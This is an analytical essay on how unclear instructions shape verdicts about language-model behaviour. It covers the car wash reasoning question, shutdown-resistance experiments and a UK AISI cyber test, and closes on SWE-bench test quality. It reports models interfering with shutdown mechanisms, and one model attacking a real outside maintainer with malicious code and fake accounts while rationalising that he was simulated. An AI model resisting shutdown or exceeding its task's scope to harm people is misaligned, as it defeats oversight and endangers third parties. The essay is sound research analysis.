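A rewording can also change behaviour through emphasis. If a model complies more often after researchers clarify shutdown instructions, it may have misunderstood the original wording, or it may give more weight to a forceful instruction. Researchers can test this with a version that is just as long and emphatic but still allows both readings. If compliance rises as much with that version, the improvement did not come from ruling out one of the readings.

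## Requests that leave a premise unstated

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." All four chat assistants recommended walking. Critics took "drive" to be the only right answer, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The request doesn't mention this requirement or say where the car is.

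IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes two reactions to the question as it spread. Sceptics saw proof that the models were not very intelligent, and defenders blamed the people who had written an unclear question.

### What a cooperative listener would infer

The philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975 how listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out. They assume the speaker is cooperating by giving as much information as the listener needs and no more (the maxim of quantity), saying only what they believe (quality), being relevant (relation) and being clear (manner). *The Social Side of Language* (Oxford University Press) explains that when a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners often assume the speaker had a reason for breaking it.

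The car wash question is odd because its first sentence seems to answer it. Someone who wants to wash a car parked outside their home has no obvious reason to ask. At least three readings might explain the question.

| Reading | Answer | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The asker is testing common sense | drive | Nothing in the words announces a test |
| The asker wants to know how a person should travel 50 metres | walk | Why the asker mentioned washing the car |
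| The car is already at the car wash | walk | Why the asker didn't say so |

The common-sense reading explains all the wording. The asker gives the distance to tempt the listener into the wrong answer, and leaves out the requirement to see whether the listener will supply it. "Drive" is also the right answer if the asker is sincere and hasn't thought the question through.

Reading the question as being only about the trip leaves the first sentence with no role, which conflicts with the maxim of relation. Spicker makes this argument about a similar exchange, in which someone asked whether to drive to the car wash and an assistant recommended the fifteen-minute walk for health and environmental reasons. Spicker concludes that the assistant answered a different question. The viral version makes that mistake easier because it offers walking as an option and gives a distance short enough to make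 walking attractive.

The idea that the car is already at the car wash is easier to defend, because it makes the question sincere and leaves both walking and driving possible, at least if the asker has another vehicle. But it conflicts with the maxim of quantity, because a cooperative speaker would mention something so unusual. *The Car Wash Test*, a Substack post, argues that a listener should assume the defaults when the speaker mentions no special circumstances: the user is with the car, it can be driven, and they want to wash it at the nearby car wash.

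An odd question can be a sign that the asker's situation is unusual. Suppose that 2% of people on their way to a car wash have already left the car there, and that 1% of those people would ask whether to walk or drive. If only 0.01% of the others would ask, then about two thirds of sincere askers have already left their car at the car wash. These figures are invented and leave out people who ask the question as a test, but they show why a listener who trusts the asker might reasonably look for an unusual situation. The listener should then state the assumption, as in "walk, if your car is already there". Asking where the car is would also work, though Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thinks a chatbot that kept asking such questions would soon become annoying.

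### Fifty-three models

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the original question for Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give their reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 wrongly chose "walk" every time.

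Some of the 11 right answers came with bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro produced the argument that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In all ten later runs, Sonar produced the same argument but recommended walking.

The explanations for "walk" were mostly that the distance was short and that walking would save fuel. These reasons fit a question about the trip alone, but they would also be natural to give someone whose car was already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". Wunderlich objects that the car is at home, but the question doesn't specify that, and the advice makes sense if the car is already at the car wash. Other answers don't fit that assumption. In Opper's raw results, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommends walking partly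 because it will let the user "easily transport your car to the wash".

### Changing the instructions

If models say "walk" because they assume that the car is already there, telling them that it isn't should change the answer. Jo (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, using a distance of 100 metres and 20 trials for each set of instructions.

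| Added to the question | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, plus facts about the user and a car parked in the driveway | 6 |
| The role, plus a template for reasoning | 17 |
| The role, the template and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

Even when the model was told that the car was in the driveway, 14 of its 20 answers were wrong, so a mistake about the car's location can't explain most of this model's failures. The template helped much more, even though it added no facts. It required the model to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, and 17 of 20 answers were right. The model described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash in all 17 of those answers, and framed it around the person in the three wrong ones.

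This is some of the best evidence that the model was answering a question about the trip alone. However, the template changes how the model works, because the task the model writes down influences the rest of its answer. The written tasks therefore don't show how the model read the question without the template.

Jo also followed up wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" When the original question had no added instructions, the model switched to driving in 19 of 20 cases. It could evidently use the requirement once someone pointed it out, although Jo acknowledges that the follow-up is a leading question.

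In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same template to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ten lines of instructions, the model chose "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. When the template was part of the instructions for a commercial interview-coaching tool, which ran to more than 60 lines, the model chose "drive" in 0% of trials with one user profile and 30% with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the template, correctly identifying that the car had to be there.

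Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before reasoning. That would explain the contradictory reply. But the long and short instructions differed in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that this order caused it.

### Changing the distance

For someone who needs to bring a car, the distance should make no difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models. At each distance *d* they calculated a score:

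*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each answer, so a positive score means the model favours walking. The comparison question was about a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good basis for deciding whether to walk.

A model that treated the requirement as decisive would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. None of the seven produced the flat line that this predicts. The score fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash simply lowered it by a roughly constant amount δ, which ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 depending on the model:

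*s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + δ

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so it still strongly favoured walking. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving at 100 metres. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, at 0.9, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer.

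These curves make it hard to say that the models simply misread the question. A model that thought the question was only about a trip, or that the car was already there, should treat the car wash like the coffee shop. Qwen3-4B's results also don't fit a model that reads the question correctly only some of the time. At 10 metres its odds favoured walking by about 360,000 to 1, so it could be treating the requirement as decisive in only a tiny share of cases. If that share were the same at every distance, it could not have cut the distance at which driving became the favoured answer from 10 kilometres to 1 kilometre. The goal of washing the car seems to be one consideration among others, and a short distance outweighs it.

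This evidence has limits. The coffee questions don't mention a car, and the word "car" alone may make "drive" more likely. The researchers also measured the models' preferences before the models had written any reasoning.

### Taking the requirement away

A model can answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. Li and colleagues point out that asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish these two reasons. The car can stay at home for that trip, so a model that understands why the car was needed before should switch to "walk".

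They applied this idea to 100 everyday scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with a hidden requirement and one in which a small edit removed it, such as changing a couch to a lamp that a person could carry. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table gives results for four of the models and for the people who checked the scenarios.

| | Chose the option that meets the requirement when it applied | Chose the same option when it did not apply |
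|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Li and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to measure how far a model's choice depends on the requirement. A model that always said "drive" would be right every time the car was needed but would score zero on this measure. All ten models applied the requirement when it was absent more often than they missed it when it was present. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when the requirement applied but fell to fourth once the researchers counted both versions.

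The models still made the original kind of error. When an object had to be at the destination, as the car did in the car wash question, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to almost 100% for other kinds of requirement. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

The paired versions also cast doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. Jo tested only questions where driving was right, so the improvement from 0 to 17 out of 20 could partly reflect a stronger tendency to say "drive". Li and colleagues tried three prompts that asked for more careful reasoning on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, a gain of about 4 percentage points when DeepSeek R1 was asked to break the goal into steps. When a fourth prompt asked it to imagine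 that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 applied requirements that did not exist 31 percentage points more often.

A grader can make the same mistake. With a marking guide that described the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where that requirement no longer applied. With a guide that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, the model made no errors.

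### Known but not used

A model can misread a question and, as a result, fail to use relevant knowledge. For example, it may have learned that a car wash needs a car but still treat a question about going to a car wash as one about a short trip, where that fact doesn't matter. Showing that the model has this knowledge therefore doesn't rule out a misreading.

Answers that mention the requirement but still recommend walking are more revealing, because the models had considered the errand as well as the trip. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the user had to take the car into an automatic wash, but chose "walk". About 10% of the failures in Jo's first study were like this.

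*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for this pattern on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. The requests included numbers that invited a calculation, and a model passed only if it identified the problem and declined to produce a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. In another 13.5% of cases it recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway, which GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of cases. In such cases, the models could usually supply the underlying knowledge when tested on it without the original task. The researchers had selected requests that made a strong model fail, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

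Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the internal activity of two open-weight models whether a hidden requirement applied. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then took internal activity from a prompt that stated the requirement and inserted it while the model processed a prompt that didn't. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer, by 6.4 on a logarithmic scale like the one above, but left GPT-OSS-20B almost unchanged.

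That paper's title overstates its evidence. A probe can succeed by detecting differences in wording, and the scenarios came from an earlier benchmark in which the paired versions differed in length by about ten words on average. The experiment with inserted activity is better evidence that the information can affect the answer, but it worked in only one of the two models. Together with the contradictory replies, it suggests that some failures come from not using a known requirement, but it doesn't show that most do.

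### How later models answer

*The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, May 2026) reports 51 new runs in consumer chat apps, 21 of them failures. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Horrocks began the question with "My car is dirty" and never mentioned wanting to wash it, which left the model even more to infer.

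More recent models have mostly chosen "drive" in polls on Opper's website, which record one answer per model. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all chose it in *I want to wash my car*. In *I need to wash my car*, where the question said "need" instead of "want" and put driving first, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "drive", but Grok 4.3 chose "walk". Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also mentioned cases where walking would be right, such as a trip to buy supplies. These polls don't include the models released in autumn 2026.

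Later success is hard to interpret because the question has become famous. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that models had already learned it. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro answered "drive" and cited articles about the car wash test. GPT-5.2 never chose "drive" in Wunderlich's ten repeated runs, but did in a later Opper poll. Asking about the gift card would be more informative, since a model that had only memorised the answer would probably still say "drive".

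### What human disagreement shows

Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". With so many participants, random sampling error is less than one percentage point. But the survey gives little evidence of how the other 28.5% understood the question, because they chose between two buttons and gave no reasons.

Some participants may have thought that the car was already at the car wash. Others may have noticed only the short distance, or clicked without reading. If 57% of participants had chosen at random and everyone else had chosen "drive", the result would have been the same. That much guessing is unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out. The survey also can't support Wunderlich's comparison between the average person and GPT-5, which chose "drive" in seven runs out of ten, because asking 10,000 people once each doesn't show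 how consistently each person would answer.

The raters in the study by Li and colleagues were more careful and had more options, including "both", "depends" and "neither". They still chose the option that met the requirement in 96.5% of ratings where it applied. Some of that agreement comes from selection, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. The list of rejected scenarios includes the identifier of the car wash scenario from their earlier benchmark. The raters may not have disagreed about its answer, because a scenario could also fail for unnatural wording or low confidence.

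Another rejected scenario depended on a post office's rules for passport appointments. Raters chose to walk no matter how the researchers worded it, because the rules weren't common knowledge. A model that made the same choice would have shown little about its reasoning. The car wash scenario is different, because almost anyone who knows what a car wash does also knows that the car has to be there.

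People also make mistakes on questions they understand, as the Linda problem showed, so a large minority answer doesn't necessarily mean the question has another reasonable reading. A better survey would ask people who chose "walk" where they had imagined the car was. If many said it was already at the car wash, there would be a much stronger case for calling the failure contested. If most changed their answer when asked, they had probably just made a mistake.

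Until someone runs that survey, the answer "walk" alone is best treated as a failure when nothing in the conversation suggests that the car is elsewhere. An earlier message about dropping the car off that morning would change the verdict. "Drive, unless your car is already there" would be a good answer in either case.

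## Unclear instructions as an explanation of misconduct

A request can contain two conflicting instructions without making clear which takes priority. If a model breaks one to follow the other, critics may see disobedience, while defenders say that the model misjudged the priority. Unlike in the car wash dispute, critics in these cases also infer a motive, such as a wish to stay switched on or indifference to harming people.

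### Finishing the task or allowing shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of simple maths problems, which they requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut down the computer they were working on. A model could make the request and lose the chance to finish, or it could interfere with the shutdown mechanism. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

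Palisade had not yet told the models to allow shutdown in those runs, so it is debatable whether the interference counts as a failure. When Palisade added that instruction, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the request set two goals without ranking them. A model that lets the computer shut down cannot submit its answers. The researchers rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions.

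| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning of a shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No conflict, because shutdown comes only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

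The clearer wordings also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version.

DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Saving work or submitting answers early also counted as non-compliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether because it treated inaction as the way to accept shutdown, and the wording that reached 100% also told it to keep requesting problems. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling Gemini how to comply.

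Gemini's written reasoning fits DeepMind's explanation. When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This misreading differs from confusion about which instruction takes priority, because it may lead a model to treat getting round the shutdown as the whole point of the task.

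The version with no conflict is better evidence about motive than the rewordings because it adds no forceful language. A model that disliked shutdown for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing the problems as before, but all three models complied every time. They could still dislike shutdown slightly, if any instruction is enough to override that dislike.

### What remained under explicit instructions

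Palisade also tried clearer wordings, which reduced the interference but did not end it. When models were told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of tests. DeepMind's researchers then tried Palisade's wordings in their version of the test and found them less effective than their own.

BlueDot, which runs short AI safety projects, published a small replication using Palisade's code and counting method. o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs when the instruction included the same clause about the unfinished task, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It interfered in none of 100 runs when the wording was modelled on DeepMind's. The difference in counting therefore can't explain why the two teams disagreed. However, the replication changed several parts of the request at once, and zero in 100 runs is compatible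 with a true rate of up to about 3%. The corresponding limit for DeepMind's 1,000 runs is about 0.3%.

These results count against the claim that the instructions were ambiguous. Nobody could reasonably read "even if you have not completed the task" as putting the maths first, so interference despite that wording is a robust failure. Even stronger wording eliminated the interference in o4-mini, which suggests that the model had understood the original instruction but given it too little weight. DeepMind's design doesn't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of meaning.

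Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), expands the testing to thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports more than 100,000 trials. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected how often models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, as DeepMind would expect. But some models interfered up to 97% of the time even when the instruction explicitly forbade it.

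The 97% and DeepMind's 0% are compatible, since they come from different wordings and DeepMind tested only three models. Still, ambiguity poorly explains the higher figure. A ban on interfering with shutdown matters only when a model has some reason to interfere, most obviously an unfinished task. If the task overrode the ban, the ban would have no effect in the situation it was written for.

Models also obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI says it trains its models to rank developers' instructions above users'. If the models had disobeyed only because they were unsure which instruction ranked higher, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have made them obey it more often.

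### The argument about self-preservation

Commenters on DeepMind's post mostly discussed what the original finding had been evidence for. Many AI safety researchers expect *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. For example, a system finishing a set of maths problems and one running a factory both do better if nobody turns them off.

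One commenter argued that this was the interesting part of Palisade's result, and that DeepMind had not explained it away. Current models also tend to follow explicit instructions, so a clear enough instruction can probably suppress any single behaviour. Suppressing shutdown resistance this way shows that the instruction outweighed the reasoning for staying on, but it doesn't show that the model never followed that reasoning. The commenter guessed that DeepMind's wording would stop a model from blocking its shutdown but not from, say, reporting its user to the government.

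A DeepMind author answered by distinguishing a narrow form of self-preservation from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing the task it was just given. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The author thought that instruction-following and the narrow form explained everything in the experiments. The author called the distinction a crux, because if a model's goals come from the request, developers can put limits in the request too, and the worst dangers become fairly tractable.

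The commenter didn't think the distinction changed the risk much. If almost any goal gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown, a model that works this out again in every session will behave much like one with a lasting drive to survive.

Another participant asked whether a general statement would be enough, such as telling the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent. The DeepMind author said no, because the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation. This concession means that the instruction has to name the conduct, and developers can name only the conduct they have thought of.

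They also disagreed about how unclear the original instructions were. A commenter compared the test to a maths quiz where the organiser has told you to let anyone take your pen, so hiding it would be strange. The DeepMind author compared it instead to an escape room where a voice warns that picking up the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the warning was part of the puzzle. The escape room comparison is partly convincing because the maths was trivial and the warning was dramatic. But the model could only guess whether it was in a game, while escape room players know they are.

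DeepMind's result counts against a strong survival drive, which should have appeared when the model learned that a newer one would replace it. The result can't settle the rest of the argument, because both sides expected clear instructions to remove the behaviour. The concern about a model pursuing its task past a stated limit doesn't depend on a survival drive, and the 97% figure directly supports that concern.

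When Palisade told models that they would never run again after the shutdown, all of them interfered substantially more often, which suggested that unclear instructions were not the whole explanation. But Palisade thought the warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised it as fiction. A commenter on Palisade's report then rewrote the request as a scoring rule that gave a model points for allowing an announced shutdown, and under that rule the same warning made little difference. The commenter concluded that the models behave as if someone will grade them at the end, but had found the new wording by trial and error on two of the models tested.

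### The attack on an outside maintainer

The second dispute concerns harm to other people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a challenge that required retrieving a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

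In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so an obvious defence is that it took them for characters in the exercise. This is plausible because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet and disabled some safety filters. It also hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute admitting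 that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. In August, the institute did not know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

However, the task specified which networks to attack, and neither the maintainer nor the project was part of those networks. A false belief is therefore a defence only if it explains the attack and the model had decent grounds for it.

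### Telling the model that its target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the defence for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models can process only so much text at once, so on long tasks they periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made as many as 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise. The model resumed work from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access.

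The edits were explicit. One said the maintainer was not an authorised target, another warned of consequences for real people, and a third said the attack wouldn't lead to the flag. With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. "Continued" here includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one.

The researchers then added a section that ruled the maintainer out of scope in capital letters, told the model not to attack and asked it to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

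If the attack had depended on the belief that the maintainer was fictional, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it less common, but the edits adding that evidence did not change the model's conduct. This was probably not because the model ignored them. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation in separate runs, its answers changed, and after about four edits it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

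This gap appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, all of which usually recognised the harm when asked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). A direct question also draws the model's attention to something it may never have considered while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the attack continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

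The researchers note that a limit on scope would normally come from the developer or user, but they had put theirs in the model's own summary. That summary also still listed ways to continue the attack among its next steps, and Mythos 5 may have given this existing plan more weight than the facts beside it. This could explain some of the persistence, but it doesn't help the defence, because a model that continues because it already has a plan isn't acting on a belief that its target is fictional.

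### The grounds for the belief

Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues examined its reasons. They listed 15 arguments that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, but the year really was 2026.

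Some arguments were circular. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In 17%, it treated the main reason not to attack as evidence that attacking was allowed, arguing that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on one.

All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of *motivated reasoning*, in which convenience influences a conclusion more than the evidence does. The one-sidedness alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a model defending the false answer had fewer good arguments available.

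The way the answers changed during the attack is a better sign. With all 16 edits in place, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. Another model, Opus 5, judged that what Mythos 5 had observed was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. The belief grew stronger even though the evidence was mostly against it, so it looks more like a result of the attack than its cause.

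This doesn't mean the model was lying about what it believed. In another experiment, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models usually did. This result is consistent with a sincere but badly supported belief. But it is hard to judge how unreasonable the conclusion was in that experiment, because the environment was itself a simulation.

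The defence is stronger in four earlier incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, because the request itself contained the false premise. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. A false statement from the testers excuses a model for starting with the wrong belief, but much less for keeping that belief once the evidence contradicts it.

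### When the model is right that it is in a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a cybersecurity challenge, a specified target, and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and what reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
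|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | scope or harm |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | scope or harm |
| Opus 5 | 1% | scope or harm |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | scope or harm |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | scope or harm |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to judge because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that its attacks were still outside the task's scope, in response to the possible objection that its 32% attack rate was play-acting that could not have harmed anyone. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment (a failure to act as the model's developers intend), even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

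Their best argument is that models also think situations are staged in real use. OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its own internal traffic. A model that is willing to do harm whenever it thinks a situation is staged could do real harm when it is mistaken. Anthropic similarly advises Claude in its published principles that, even when it suspects a test, it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). By its developer's own standard, then, a sincere belief that this was a test would not have excused Mythos 5.

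Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. A model may be more likely to attack if it thinks its target is fictional, but less likely if it thinks researchers are checking its conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked far less. Their lower attack rates could come from better training, better detection of tests, or both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement.

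### From rates to motives

A motive predicts behaviour across several situations, so rewording the instructions once rarely identifies it. Three explanations in the shutdown dispute make different predictions only in some situations.

| Explanation | When the request clearly puts shutdown first | When shutdown comes after the task | When no instruction forbids a harmful shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
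| The model can't tell which instruction comes first | complies | complies | avoids it if the harm is plain |
| It puts the task above any limit that isn't forceful | complies if the wording is forceful | complies | takes it |
| It strongly wants to stay switched on | resists | resists | no clear prediction |

DeepMind's experiments cover the first two situations. They count against a strong wish to stay on, at least in three models, but the other two explanations predict the same results. When a clarification brings the rate down to zero, it shows that this model complies under this wording and that whatever drives the behaviour is weaker than the instruction, but it doesn't show that the model had misunderstood the original wording.

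The institute's 16 edits come close to the third situation. They made the harm clear and put the maintainer out of scope, but did not include a direct order. Mythos 5 kept attacking until it received one, and then usually stopped. This fits a model that puts its task above anything short of a forceful prohibition better than it fits one that thought the maintainer was not a real person. An unchanged attack rate supports that conclusion only if the model understood the clarification, and its changed answers suggest that it did.

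None of this shows that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably driven towards completing its task, and that its training may have rewarded conclusions that let it continue. They call their evidence for this indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. The explanation fits less well with one of their edits, in which Mythos 5 had read that the attack would not lead to the flag. A model focused on finishing the task would then have had a reason to try something else.

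The motive behind good conduct is just as hard to identify. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0% in the broader evaluation, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might behave differently when an attack is easier.

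## Tests that check more or less than the request

In the shutdown and hacking disputes, researchers reviewed a model's actions before deciding what it had done wrong. Most coding benchmarks leave that decision to a program that runs the model's code and records a pass or a fail. If the checks written into that program differ from the request, the benchmark in effect grades the code on a task the model was never shown.

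### How a bug report becomes a test item

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can report a problem with one of them by posting a description, called an *issue*, on GitHub, the website that hosts their code. A contributor may then propose a change to the code, called a *pull request*. It often includes *unit tests*, short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves correctly. If the project's maintainers approve the pull request, they merge it into the code.

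OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark turns this history into a test item. The request consists of the issue text and the code from before the fix. The model edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader runs tests from the pull request that failed before the original fix and passed after it, which are supposed to show whether the edit solves the problem. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check whether the edit broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

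Different people therefore often write the request and the standard, and neither means to write an evaluation. The person who reported the problem was writing to maintainers, who could ask questions. The person who fixed it wrote tests to show that one particular change worked, and had no reason to make them accept other solutions.

One item comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function's `copy` setting did nothing, and ended the report by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" A model could reasonably make the setting work, or conclude that the behaviour was intended. The developers instead decided to warn users that the setting would be removed in a later version. The test therefore checks for a warning whose text matches wording they agreed on in the pull request discussion. The model sees neither the discussion nor the wording, so it would almost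 certainly fail even if it guessed that it should add a warning.

### Tests that reject working fixes

OpenAI tried to remove such items in 2024. It had 93 developers review 1,699 items, with three reviewers per item, and discarded an item if any reviewer found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the items, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on these with the best supporting software, compared with 16% on the original set. Scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, so the increase did not come only from removing hard items.

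By early 2026 progress on the new set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the items.

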